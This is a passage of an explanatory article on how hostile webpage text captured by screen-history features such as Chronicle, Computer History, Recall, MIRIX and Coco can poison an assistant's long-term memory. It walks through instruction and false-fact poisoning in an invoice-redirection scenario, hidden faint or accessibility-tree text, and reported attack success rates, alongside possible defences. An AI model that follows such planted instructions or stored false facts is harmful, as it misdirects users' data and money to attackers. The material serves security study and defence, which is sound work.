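# Persistent poisoning of assistant memory through captured screen content

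## What is a screen history, and how does an assistant use it?

A screen history is a continuing record of what a computer displayed and what its user did, kept so that an AI assistant can consult it later. The appeal is mostly convenience. If a user asks for "the planning document I was working on yesterday", an example from OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, the assistant can use the record to find the file without being told its name or location. OpenAI, Microsoft and several research groups have built systems that keep such records.

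However, much of what appears on a screen during a working day comes from other people, through webpages, emails, shared documents and comment threads. Software that records the screen captures their words along with the user's own.

Assistants keep records because the language models underneath them carry nothing over from one conversation to the next on their own. A model produces a reply from its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its input, which is the text and images that the surrounding software assembles for that request. *MIRIX* (Wang and Chen, 2025) describes most personal assistants as stateless unless someone supplies the context again. Memory features get round this with ordinary file storage. Software writes short notes during or after one session and adds some of them to the input of a later one. Each note is a memory entry, and choosing entries and adding them to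 the input for a new request is called retrieval. *Memories*, OpenAI's documentation for this feature in the coding assistant Codex, lists stable preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls as typical contents.

The model receives retrieved notes as text, alongside the developer's rules and the user's request. Developers mark off these parts, and training teaches the model to give some more authority than others, but it isn't guaranteed to do so. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which someone other than the user or developer places instructions in content that the model reads. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a webpage that contains a sentence telling AI assistants to do something else. The model sometimes follows that instruction, although its writer never had access to the conversation.

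In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or hostile entry into the assistant's memory store, where it can affect later sessions. The entry may be an instruction poison, which tells the assistant to do something, or a false-fact poison, which only states something untrue, such as that a project's files have moved to a different address. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security blog post written soon after ChatGPT gained a memory feature, named both kinds, along with the deletion of a user's memories.

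An ordinary injection normally stops working when the conversation closes, because the hostile text is no longer in the model's input. It can do harm again only if the assistant reopens the page. A stored injection stays in the assistant's memory, and retrieval adds it to new conversations. TechRadar's *Hacker creates false memories in ChatGPT to steal victim data* described an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which every future conversation had the same vulnerability once the injected text was in memory. By the time the text is retrieved, the user may have forgotten the page, and its owner may have taken it down. A filter that inspects webpages will miss the text, because it now comes from the assistant's own files.

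Screen histories also make it easier for an attacker to get content into an assistant's memory. The Embrace The Red post looked at three routes (connected apps, uploaded documents and browsing), and in each the assistant reads the content as part of a task. With a screen history, the user only has to look at the page. Daniel Vaughan, a developer who writes about Codex, calls this a "passive ingestion channel" into memory in his post *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline* (2026).

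The systems differ considerably in their engineering, but four steps describe them all well enough to compare. The software first captures screen content as images or text. A model, here called the summariser, usually turns the captures into short entries. The software then stores the result and later retrieves some of it.

### Chronicle and Computer History

OpenAI released Chronicle on 20 April 2026 as an opt-in research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers using Codex on a Mac. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex, a Recall-like memory feature* (2026) cites the company's announcement for the date.

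Chronicle captured screenshots and, according to OpenAI's documentation page, *Chronicle*, saved them in a temporary folder. While running, it deleted any that were more than six hours old. It periodically started a short-lived Codex session in the background to summarise recent activity. That session could use selected frames, text that recognition software had extracted from the images, timing information and local file paths. OpenAI's servers did the processing. The summariser was the user's ordinary Codex model by default, but a setting allowed a different one, and the example in the documentation is a "mini" model. The model that read whatever strangers had put on the screen could therefore be weaker than the model that later acted on the notes.

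The notes were Markdown files (plain text with light formatting marks) stored unencrypted on the user's disk. Users could read, edit and delete them, though OpenAI advised against adding new information by hand. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* reports that the memories stayed indefinitely, although the screenshots disappeared within hours.

When the user opened a later session, relevant memory contents could become part of its input. According to OpenAI, if a better source existed, such as a file, a Slack thread or a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase), Codex used the memory to identify that source and then read it directly. This helps accuracy because the assistant works from the original rather than a summary. But it also means that a memory entry can cause a wrong answer without containing one, by leading the assistant to the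 wrong document.

OpenAI warns in its documentation that Chronicle increases exposure to prompt injection from screen content. It gives the example of a user browsing a site with malicious instructions, which Codex may then follow.

Computer History replaced Chronicle on 13 August 2026. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* quotes OpenAI calling it "a rebuilt system rather than a rename". The largest change is that it captures activity through the accessibility functions of macOS and takes no screenshots. These functions exist so that screen readers and similar tools can tell a blind user what is in a window. They also let an application read the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on screen, and register events such as clicks, typing and switches between apps.

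OpenAI's screen history can include the text of an ordinary webpage open in an ordinary window, so a hostile page could get its own wording into the record. The *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes mention only "interaction events", which sounds like a log of the user's own actions, but a fuller OpenAI description quoted by Help Net Security adds "text and other context" available through the accessibility functions. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* lists what that covers: window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser, the names of elements that the user clicks, and text as the user types it. Photographs, video and audio are not recorded, but a video's title and description are, and so are a call's live captions if they are turned on. Masked password fields and private browsing windows are exempt, and users can exclude other apps and sites.

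A screen history grows quickly. Kaspersky cites tests by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of normal use produced around 3,500 events, or roughly 290 every ten minutes. When a reviewer opened the files on his own Mac for MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, the summariser had written an entry every ten minutes, and one entry was just under 700 words. At that rate, an eight-hour day yields 48 entries and something like 33,000 words. Vaughan recommends going through the timeline once a week, which means about 240 entries for a five-day week. Few people are likely to read them closely enough to notice one odd sentence.

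The MacStories reviewer printed parts of an entry. The file opens with a title, a description and a list of the apps in use. A third-person narrative follows ("The user continued writing..."), then a list under the heading "Important non-obvious context about the user", then a more detailed account of the ten minutes. The summariser was careful in places. For example, it recorded that the user had queued an image for upload, but noted that it had not observed a completed upload. The list about the user also reports what a webpage displayed, in this case one queued item and an upload button. This is harmless and even useful here, but it shows how the format places a statement from a page under a heading about the person viewing it, in the same voice as the rest of the file.

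Storage works as it does in Chronicle, but with different retention periods. The raw event files stay in the ChatGPT app's data container on the Mac for up to 48 hours, though Kaspersky reports that they are deleted earlier, once the summary is ready. The Markdown memories remain until a person deletes them. They are unencrypted, and other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them. Most of the press coverage concerned this exposure. Retention also matters for poisoning, because the evidence of where bad information came from can disappear before the memory does. If a user reads a misleading page on Monday morning, the events that would identify the page are gone by Wednesday morning, but the entry derived from it can still be there a month later.

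ChatGPT and Codex both draw on the memories. According to Vaughan, the files sit in the same directory tree as ordinary Codex memories, so a Codex session in the terminal can access them without a separate opt-in. He also says they apply to everything the user does on the machine, whereas a project's own memories apply to one codebase. If so, something a person read in a browser could inform a later programming session. IT Brief New Zealand reports that interaction events may also enter a chat as context along with the memory contents, so the assistant may sometimes see raw records as well as the summary. The assistant can also take actions. When the MacStories reviewer asked Codex to send a draft to a colleague, it found the file and put it into the right message thread. Computer History can also suggest turning a repeated activity into a "skill", a saved procedure that the assistant carries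 out on request.

Deleting an entry may not remove every trace of it. Kaspersky notes that OpenAI's rules for chats apply to summaries once they enter a conversation, and OpenAI's release notes for business users describe a ChatGPT memory that draws on past chats. That memory could in principle draw on a conversation that used a bad entry, even after the entry itself is deleted.

For Computer History, OpenAI repeats its earlier warning almost word for word, saying that ChatGPT or Codex might follow malicious instructions on a website that the user visits. Both warnings are accurate, but the example in each describes ordinary indirect prompt injection. It does not make clear that the assistant could follow the instructions weeks after the visit.

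The feature is off by default and requires the separate Memories setting to be on. In companies, an administrator has to allow it before anyone can opt in. At launch it was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI lifted that restriction for Pro and Business users a week later, on 20 August, and its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list no further change to Computer History up to 30 October.

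### Recall, and what local storage protects against

Microsoft's Recall, a feature of Windows computers sold as Copilot+ PCs, is the best-known screen history and has the strictest data handling. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, does all processing on a dedicated chip in the device, and stores the screenshots in an encrypted local database. Opening the database requires a biometric check through Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system. The Next Web contrasts this with Chronicle, which sent its images to OpenAI's servers and left its notes unprotected. But the same article reports that a security researcher showed in early 2026 that Recall's encrypted database could be exploited.

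These measures control who can read the record, but they don't affect what gets written into it. A hostile paragraph on a webpage enters an encrypted database the same way it enters a plain text file, because both record what appears on the user's screen. Someone choosing between these products for privacy has good reason to prefer Recall's design, but encryption and local processing do not protect against poisoning.

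Recall's exposure to poisoning depends on whether a person or an assistant retrieves the screenshots. A person who searches them sees the original page, with its layout and address, and can judge it. An assistant that reads them receives the page's text as input, as described above. A screen history that only its owner consults can mislead the owner but cannot steer an agent. Any release of Recall that gave agents access to its snapshots would therefore change the risk, even if the encryption stayed the same.

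### MIRIX and Coco

Research prototypes are worth including because their designers publish details that companies leave out, and because the prototypes do more with the screen history than companies' products do.

MIRIX takes a screenshot every 1.5 seconds, or 40 a minute, and throws away images that closely resemble earlier ones. When 20 distinct screenshots have accumulated, typically after about a minute, it updates its memory. Wang and Chen divide that memory into six types, each with a software agent in charge of it:

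- Core memory holds lasting facts about the user and the assistant's own persona, and it is always in view.
- Episodic memory holds events with their times.
- Semantic memory holds facts about people, things and concepts.
- Procedural memory holds step-by-step instructions for tasks.
- Resource memory holds documents, in full or in part.
- The knowledge vault holds details such as addresses and credentials word for word.

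The type of memory determines how long a mistake lasts and how often it matters. Semantic entries are meant to persist until something overwrites them. Core memory entries are included in every conversation, whether or not they are relevant. Procedural memory consists of instructions by design, so a rule such as "never store anything that reads like an instruction" would disable it. Entries do carry some information about their origin. A semantic entry has a field for its source, and an episodic entry has a field for the actor behind the event. But the actor can only be the user or the assistant, so the field cannot identify a third party whose words were on the screen.

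Before the assistant answers, MIRIX has it generate a topic, searches the memory for that topic, and inserts the results into the system prompt. Developers normally put their standing instructions in the system prompt, and models are trained to give it particular weight. Text from a webpage can therefore end up in the most trusted part of the model's input.

Wang and Chen tested the system on between 5,000 and 20,000 screenshots from each of three doctoral students, covering a month of computer use. It answered questions about that activity with 35% higher accuracy than a standard retrieval baseline and needed 99.9% less storage. Nearly every system here summarises screenshots because a month of high-resolution images takes up a lot of storage and is slow to search. But the summary replaces the original images, so any later check on whether an entry is true has to rely on the summary alone.

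Coco, a desktop agent from researchers at NVIDIA, Stanford and other institutions, appeared in November 2026. Its purpose is to offer help before the user asks. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built it around an Observer Agent, a model that examines the screen continuously and can run entirely on a local machine. The software keeps a screenshot only if it differs enough from the last one kept, apart from the opening and closing frames of each batch, which it always keeps. At each step the observer computes

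(yₜ, hₜ) = O(sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

where sₜ stands for the current screenshots with their times, hₜ₋₁ for the context that memory supplied from earlier steps, and yₜ is 1 if the agent should offer help and 0 if it should stay quiet. The observer also writes a short text with its observation, its guess at the user's intent and its reason for the decision. All of this goes into long-term memory.

Coco uses its observations to infer statements about the user, called propositions, with a method taken from the earlier General User Model. The model periodically reads a run of observations and writes down the patterns it finds. For each new proposition, the software looks up the most similar existing ones, and the model decides whether the evidence supports adding a new statement or revising an old one. Coco links every proposition to the observations that support it. This is more record-keeping than the commercial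 products are known to do, and it would let an investigator trace a strange belief about the user back to the observations behind it. However, the links go back only as far as the observer's own text, so if the observer misread a stranger's claim as a fact about the user, they lead to the misreading.

Retrieval combines the most recent observations with the propositions closest in meaning to the current one to form hₜ, the context for the next step. The agent that helps the user receives the same context and can search the memory further. Because hₜ also feeds back into the observer, a memory entry influences both the assistant's answers and how the observer interprets and records the next screenshots.

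Coco can also retrain its observer. The software counts a decision to offer help as right if the user accepts the offer and wrong if the user rejects it. The model also searches past activity for moments when it offered no help and the user then got stuck or called on an AI. It writes a corrected output for each decision it counts as wrong. The screenshots, the memory context and the corrected outputs form a training set. Coco uses this set either to adjust the model through LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights, or to rewrite a list of instructions in the observer's prompt.

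In a week-long study with ten participants, the macro-averaged F1 score for well-timed help rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed chances and unwanted interruptions. Developers are unlikely to give up that gain easily, but retraining also gives poisoning a place to persist that no other system in this group has. The training examples contain screen content and retrieved memories, and the target is the observer's whole written output, not only its yes-or-no decision. If a hostile page influenced some of those examples, deleting the memory entry afterwards would leave the adjusted weights or rewritten instructions in place. This is an inference from the design, as Shao and colleagues set out to measure the timing of help. How much a few bad examples would shift the observer is an open question.

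| System | Captures | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronicle (April to August 2026) | Periodic screenshots | Unencrypted Markdown memories, until someone deletes them | Screenshots more than six hours old |
| Computer History (since August 2026) | Interaction events and on-screen text, through accessibility functions | Unencrypted Markdown memories, until someone deletes them | Raw events, after 48 hours at most |
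| Recall | A screenshot every few seconds | The screenshots, in an encrypted local database | No separate raw stage: the screenshots are the record |
| MIRIX | A screenshot every 1.5 seconds | Entries in six types of memory, updated about once a minute | Near-duplicate screenshots |
| Coco | Screenshots, with mouse and keyboard actions | Text observations, propositions about the user, and a retrained observer | Frames that barely differ from the last one kept |

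## How does text on a screen become a lasting memory that changes later behaviour?

A stranger's text must pass through six steps to change what an assistant does: display, capture, summary, storage, retrieval and effect. The middle four are the steps described above. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into four broader steps: injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. The longer list suits screen histories better because capture and summary happen automatically there, and each is a separate chance to stop the text.

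*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misrepresents a user's preference so that an assistant forwards outgoing invoices to an attacker. An assistant without memory may leak a single invoice, but if it has memory, it may apply the false preference to every invoice afterwards.

In the version used here, a bookkeeper regularly emails approved invoices back to a supplier's accounts office. Her computer keeps a screen history much like Computer History, with a new summary every ten minutes. One day she opens a webpage with a false notice that this supplier's invoices now go to a new address. A week later she asks the assistant to send the supplier's invoice.

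### The notice as an instruction

Suppose first that the notice is written to AI assistants and tells them to use the new address. For the display step, the attacker only needs to put the notice on a page that the bookkeeper is likely to open. A web filter that blocked the page would stop the attack at this step. Pausing the recording would also stop it, and OpenAI recommends doing so during work with untrusted content, but people rarely know in advance which page is hostile.

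The software captures the window's text whether or not the bookkeeper reads it. Excluding the site would keep the notice out, but a privacy filter probably wouldn't. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh et al., 2026) presents Tempo, a research system that infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots. A model in Tempo sorts each observation into types such as banking credentials, health information and browsing activity, and predicts whether the user would want it passed on. The notice contains nothing private, so the model would probably label it as browsing activity and let it through.

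The summariser then condenses ten minutes of activity. It might leave the notice out, or record that a page displayed an instruction aimed at AI assistants, which would be accurate and fairly harmless. The attack continues if the summariser writes that invoices for this supplier should go to the new address, because that entry reads like one of the bookkeeper's own rules.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways agents write to memory. A screen history most resembles the one called compaction, in which a system event, such as the model's input reaching its length limit, triggers a summary of everything so far. The paper reports that compaction prompts typically don't require the model to distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. A prompt that required this, or a filter that caught commands before storage, could stop the notice at this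 stage.

Dash and colleagues found that agent systems typically save whatever the model selects for memory without checking it first. A developer could add a check, for example by holding back any entry that changes payment or contact details until the user approves it.

When the request comes a week later, a search by meaning is likely to retrieve the entry because both mention the supplier and an invoice. The attacker needs almost no extra effort to get this match, since a notice about the supplier's invoices naturally resembles a request about them. An expiry date of a few days would have removed the entry by then, and a ranking that favoured the company's own supplier records might have pushed it out of the results.

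The assistant's behaviour changes if the model finds the instruction in its notes and addresses the email accordingly. The software could still refuse to take a recipient from a memory of unknown origin, or show the bookkeeper the address and its source before sending. The assistant might also look up the supplier, which helps if it opens the company's real records rather than the hostile page again.

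### The notice as a false fact

Now suppose the notice says only that the supplier's accounts office has moved, and gives the new address. It doesn't mention AI or ask for anything. Fraudsters have long sent such notices to people. Dash and colleagues call the version aimed at an assistant's memory "policy conformant fact injection". The false information fits the assistant's instructions about what to remember, so the model saves it as ordinary knowledge.

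Display and capture go much as before, and blocking the page or excluding the site would still work, although a filter has less to recognise. The two versions differ mainly at the summary step. A summariser told to drop commands would keep this sentence. A good summariser may even be more likely to keep it than a poor one, because a bookkeeper's assistant ought to remember a supplier's change of address. Recording the source would help, because "A page at this web address stated that the office has moved" is a safer entry than "the office has moved".

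When saving a new address, the software could compare it with any address it already holds and flag a conflict for the user. Without this check, the software may treat the new address as a correction and overwrite the real one. It can then retrieve the false address as well as it retrieved the instruction, though the same expiry date or ranking could prevent this.

The attack can succeed without the assistant disobeying the user. The bookkeeper asked the assistant to send an invoice to the supplier, and it tries to do so, but uses the wrong address. A monitor that compared its actions with her request might well find nothing wrong. The remaining options are to check the address against an independent source or to restrict which sources the assistant may take recipients from. Xie and colleagues found that false facts took hold more often than attempts to redirect an agent's actions or change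 its preferences, so this should not be considered the milder attack.

### Why one exposure is enough

Two operations describe what happens to the notice over time:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, session t)

c = R(Mₜ, x)

After session t, the update U combines the old memory Mₜ₋₁ with what happened in the session to produce the new memory Mₜ. When the next request x arrives, retrieval R selects context c from that memory, and the model answers x with c in its input. Yang and colleagues use the same scheme with slightly different symbols, and let U stand for whatever a system does when it writes to memory, including extracting facts and merging entries. In a screen history, a session can be any stretch of recorded activity, such as ten minutes of browsing, and U covers capturing, summarising and storing it.

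If the bookkeeper sees the notice in session 12, the entry becomes part of M₁₂, which is an input to M₁₃, and so on. It stays until an update or a person removes it. The attacker needs to contribute only to session 12, and every later x comes from the bookkeeper herself.

Each request that retrieves the entry is another opportunity for harm. If the assistant misdirects an invoice with probability p on each request, independently of the others, the chance of at least one misdirected invoice in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and one invoice a month, this comes to 93% over a year. The 0.2 is arbitrary, and real requests are not independent, because a model that accepts the address once will probably accept it again. Still, a low failure rate per request is not very reassuring when the same entry can be retrieved every month.

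The attacker is less certain to succeed at the steps before the effect. Xie and colleagues calculate overall success as a product of three fractions: the share of attempts that reach memory, the share of those that a later session loads, and the share of those that achieve the attacker's aim. The effects of defences at different steps therefore multiply, so three mediocre defences that each halved one fraction would cut overall success to an eighth of its original level, at least until attackers adapted.

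The poisoned entry can also lead to new ones. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where the assistant retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where later updates create new poisoned entries or rewrite harmless ones. In their benchmark, they leave retrieved memories out of the record that the agent saves after each task, so that the system doesn't just copy old entries into new ones. This is harder to do with a screen history, because retrieved information ends up on the screen. Once the assistant has drafted the bookkeeper's email, the next ten-minute summary may record that she sent the supplier's invoice to the new address. This second entry accurately describes what she did. If she later finds and deletes the first entry, the assistant can still take the wrong address from the second.

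### From what the user saw to what the user wants

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a page, the assistant can compare the page's contents with that task, and an instruction about invoices looks out of place. A summariser processing screen history has no such user request to compare the contents with. Its job is to record whatever might matter later, so nearly anything on the screen can qualify. The summary can also omit the page's address even when the raw capture includes it, which makes the source easy to lose.

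A subtler problem is that a record of a screen is supposed to describe the person using it. "The user saw this" is a modest claim but not a very useful one, so designers want to infer what the user believes or wants. Several research groups have published the prompts they use for this, partly abridged, and they clearly saw the risk of this inference.

Sapkota and colleagues run two prompts over the same screenshots in Tempo. In the first, they tell the model to transcribe everything word for word, without summarising, and to include application names, file paths and web addresses. In the second, they ask for a description of the user's actions and caution that the content on the screen "may not be what the user is actively doing or what they believe". The caution is sensible, but the next stage, which extracts the user's actions, works from the transcript and not the description. The false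 notice would reach that stage with its wording intact, though its web address would be included too.

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) describe the General User Model, from which Coco takes its method of forming propositions. To handle the uncertainty, they have a model score how well the evidence supports each proposition. They tell the scoring model to be conservative about anything that appears on screen, because users "may have only glanced at it for a second", and to reserve high scores for content that the user is actively engaging with. The scores seem to work for their purpose. Eighteen participants judged propositions drawn from their own email. They rated all the propositions with the top score accurate, compared with 76% of propositions overall.

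Engagement is a poor guide to whether a page is accurate, though. If the bookkeeper studies the notice carefully, the score should go up even though the address is false. In one of the paper's examples, the proposition that the user is invited to a friend's wedding gets full confidence (1.0) because the invitation appears on the screen, while the guess that the user needs a suit gets 0.4. A forged invitation would presumably also get 1.0.

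Shao and colleagues, who designed Coco, tell its model "do not treat visible content as proof of a lasting preference". But in the same set of prompts, they ask it to preserve the names of people, documents and projects because these help with later retrieval. When memory returns to the observer, they introduce it as long-term personalised context about this user. A cautious guess can therefore come back under a heading that makes it look much more certain.

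All these warnings are about how the user relates to the content, not who wrote it or whether it is true. A summariser could follow them all, attributing no belief to the bookkeeper, and still record the new address as a fact about the supplier.

When a system builds inferences on other inferences, its conclusions move further from what was on the screen. Tempo does this across four levels, from single operations up to "strivings", or long-term personal pursuits. In one example, it combined classical music on YouTube, a food order, research into health-monitoring services and election news into an activity about managing homesickness and cultural identity. Still, fourteen participants generally found the resulting strivings accurate.

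*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design in which each layer works only from the output of the layer below. Users rated its insights as much deeper than the propositions of Shaikh and colleagues' system (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3) but slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), although the accuracy gap was significant in only one of three analyses. That trade-off may be fair in ordinary use, but the upper layers never receive the page that a poisoned observation came from. "Viewed a notice about a supplier's address" could become "is updating supplier records" and then "is moving suppliers to new invoicing arrangements", which sounds like the bookkeeper's own plan.

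Tempo lets users correct such conclusions and protects their corrections well. If a user locks a goal, the software blocks any update that would change it, whatever the model outputs. The caution about what the user believes is not enforced in code, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

An attacker can also cause this mistake deliberately. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports attacks in which outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store a fabricated memory about the user. That memory could influence later tasks after the original content was gone.

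### In what sense is a stored entry trusted?

Dash and colleagues write that agents treat retrieved memories as trusted knowledge, and that current systems have no robust way to track where entries came from. Both statements can be true, but only because "trusted" here means that agents rely on the memories, not that their sources have been verified.

In the formal sense, an entry is trusted if the software has marked it as trusted and behaves differently because of the mark. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a design in which new material enters as untrusted candidate memory and joins a separate store of trusted entries only if software outside the model promotes it. Trusted entries follow a fixed structure and carry little authority, which makes the memory safer but less expressive. If the bookkeeper's false address got into the trusted store, it would be fair to say that the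 system had wrongly certified it.

As far as their documentation and papers show, the screen histories described earlier have no trust mark that decides what an entry may do, though some keep a record of sources or supporting observations. The false address is "trusted" only in the sense that nothing distinguishes it from the bookkeeper's real preferences. The usual claim that poisoned content becomes trusted is therefore misleading for these products, because no component examined the notice and approved it. The missing mark still matters, because the model has to infer how much weight the entry deserves from its wording and its position in the input.

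A memory's position can give it a good deal of authority, as with MIRIX's use of the system prompt. An early version of the code that loads memories into Codex, a change titled *feat: memory read path*, inserts a memory summary into the developer's instructions. The accompanying text calls the memory folder "guidance from prior runs" and adds "This is high priority". An entry from a screen history would first have to get into that summary, but if it did, text from a stranger's webpage could be presented to the model as high-priority guidance, which nobody intended. OpenAI's documentation describes memories more modestly, as a "helpful local recall layer", and tells teams to keep mandatory rules elsewhere. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't limit what the model does with an entry once it has read it.

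### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

Xie and colleagues compare these attacks to stored cross-site scripting, a well-known weakness of websites. An attacker posts a comment containing a script, and the site saves it. When other visitors open the page, their browsers run the script with the site's permissions. Memory poisoning closely resembles this because the attacker writes the text once, someone else triggers it later, and it comes from a source that the victim's software trusts.

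However, websites have a dependable remedy that assistants lack. Before displaying a comment, a site can replace the characters that would begin a script with codes that the browser shows as ordinary text. This works because browsers have fixed rules about what counts as code. Language models have no equivalent because they receive instructions and data as one sequence with no structural division, as Dash and colleagues point out.

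The comparison is weaker still for the false-fact version, which contains nothing like a script. A site could neutralise all the code in a comment and still leave a sentence that misleads readers by giving the wrong address for invoices. Cleanup differs too. A stored script generally stays the same, character for character, so an administrator can search the database for it. A summariser, however, may have reworded the notice several times, so Xie and colleagues define the attack by whether its influence survives, even if its wording changes.

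Their second comparison, with taint propagation, fits the bookkeeper's case better. Security tools can mark data from an untrusted source, carry the mark through each later computation, and raise an alarm if marked data reaches a sensitive operation. Such a tool would need only a record that the recipient's address came from a webpage, without having to classify the notice as a command or a lie. A ten-minute summary can easily leave out where the address came from.

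## Can text the user never notices enter the history?

The bookkeeper could have read the false notice, since it was on her screen. But a screen history may also record text that she would almost certainly miss, and even text that her computer never displayed, depending on the capture method. A screenshot contains whatever the computer drew, including small print and lettering that barely differs from its background. Accessibility capture records the description that an app or webpage provides of itself, which doesn't have to match what appears on the screen.

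Hidden text is harder to defend against because the user has no reason to pause the recording or exclude the site. If she later finds the resulting entry, she won't remember seeing anything like it.

### Faint text in screenshots

Vision models can read text that people can't see. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, a study of five open-source agents that operate Android phones. They laid a harmless sentence over the screen at opacities from 2% to 20% and had six models each read the screenshots 20 times per opacity level. At 2%, four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, read the sentence every time. The weakest, a small model made for phones, read it 18 times.

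Zhang and colleagues took their threshold for human vision, about 5%, from older research, but Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested people in *When Agents See Differently*. They showed 186 participants a screenshot of a phone app with faint text at the top, and nobody mentioned it. Even after the researchers told them where to look, 37.1% couldn't see it, and about 21.5% could make it out only by zooming in or turning up the brightness. Another nine people used the app itself. None noticed the text, and only two could faintly see it afterwards.

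In both studies the faint text came from a malicious app on the phone. A webpage could show faint text without one, because it controls the colour of its own text. But Li and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the faint text, perhaps because the software shrank or compressed the image first. A recorder that shrank a large desktop screen might lose the text in the same way, which would offer some accidental protection.

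Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the five agents briefly saved each screenshot in storage that other apps could reach. In at least 19 of 20 trials with each of the four, a malicious app altered the image before the agent collected it. The fifth agent avoided this by sending its images directly to the computer. Chronicle's temporary screenshot folder looks similarly vulnerable, since OpenAI warned that other programs could access it. But a program with that much access to a Mac could probably edit the unencrypted memory files directly. That is a reason to keep malicious software off the machine, and it has little to do with what appears on the screen.

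### Hidden text in the accessibility tree

A screen reader needs names for things that have no visible text, such as an envelope icon, so developers can attach descriptions that sighted users never see. Nothing prevents a developer from putting an instruction there instead.

Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested nine places where hostile text could reach an agent on an Android phone. They ran 420 trials on Samsung phones, using two agent frameworks (MobileRun and Mobile-Use) and two open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B). In eight of the places, the text was an instruction to open the phone's settings, find the build number and report it, and an attack counted as successful only if the agent did all three. The ninth was a stored guide that MobileRun uses when planning, and the instruction there was to take a different unauthorised action.

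| Where the hostile text was | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Overlay from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Hidden accessibility node | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Terms and conditions on a webpage | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event description | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
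| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact's notes field | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Stored guide for planning | 100% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Average | 82% | 54% | 75% | 15% |

The hidden node is the most relevant case for screen histories. The researchers built an app that displayed harmless text and exposed the instruction only through the accessibility tree, so a user could not have noticed it. MobileRun's agent followed the instruction in 19 of 20 trials with Gemma and 13 of 20 with Qwen. Each Mobile-Use figure comes from only five trials, so small differences between them mean little.

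Still, the instruction in the webpage's terms and conditions worked about as well as the hidden one. An attacker may not need to hide text if they can put it somewhere people don't bother to read.

Webpages can also carry hidden text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites earlier work in which hostile labels in a page's code ended up in the browser's accessibility tree.

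### Where the tree and the screen disagree

The accessibility tree represents the screen imperfectly even without an attack. According to Seip and colleagues, a page can remove an element from the tree while leaving it visible, or move it under a different parent so it seems to belong to another part of the page. Some visible regions appear only as placeholders or empty containers. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) adds that the tree can list a page's contents in an order that a language model finds hard to interpret.

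Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, measured some of these gaps in two collections of Android screens. Among the elements that needed a description, 57% had one in the 2024 collection and 18% in the 2017 collection. The two cover different apps, so the figures don't establish that apps improved. Honest apps also contain many elements that nobody sees. In the older collection, nearly half of all nodes (48.7%) took up no space on the screen. Almost all of these were flagged as not visible, but 1,716 out of roughly three million were flagged as visible.

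Omissions from the tree can also mislead. Suppose the bookkeeper's email program displays its warning about unknown senders as a picture with no description. A history built from the tree would contain the email but not the warning.

### From live agents to a passive record

All three phone studies tested agents as they carried out a task live. None checked what a screen history would save or what an assistant would do with it a week later, so their success rates can't be used to estimate how often memory poisoning would work.

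The unseen sentence would also reach a summariser that receives the same screenshot or tree. The faint-text result applies most directly, because Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the model read the sentence, whether or not it obeyed. A summariser also has to read the screen before it can record anything. They didn't test whether a summariser would include the sentence in a summary of ten minutes of activity.

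The results of the accessibility study are harder to apply here. In most of its trials, the user's request sent the agent straight to the hostile text, for example by asking it to check the notifications. The text then had to get the agent to abandon that request and carry out several steps in another app. A summariser has no such request to abandon, and it can record a false fact without obeying any instruction. In these respects, poisoning a record should be easier than hijacking an agent.

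If an agent merely quoted or reported the hostile text, Deivasigamani and colleagues did not count this as a success or even as a sign of influence. That is reasonable when the worry is what the agent does next, but a screen history stores text by reporting what was on the screen. The 15% average for Mobile-Use with Qwen may therefore understate how often the text would enter a history, since it could have reached a summary in some of the other 85% of trials. However, an entry that clearly attributed the instruction to the app would be much safer than one that adopted it.

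### Did dropping screenshots help?

When OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, it moved from screenshots to accessibility text. There doesn't seem to be a public injection test of Computer History, so what follows is inferred from how the two products capture text. The move probably changed the kind of exposure, and whether exposure grew or shrank probably depends on what the user does all day.

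The change removed text that exists only as pixels. Computer History doesn't record photographs or the picture in a video, so words inside them should stay out of the history. This also prevents a more unusual attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which an attacker sends someone an image containing text in colour differences too slight for people to see.

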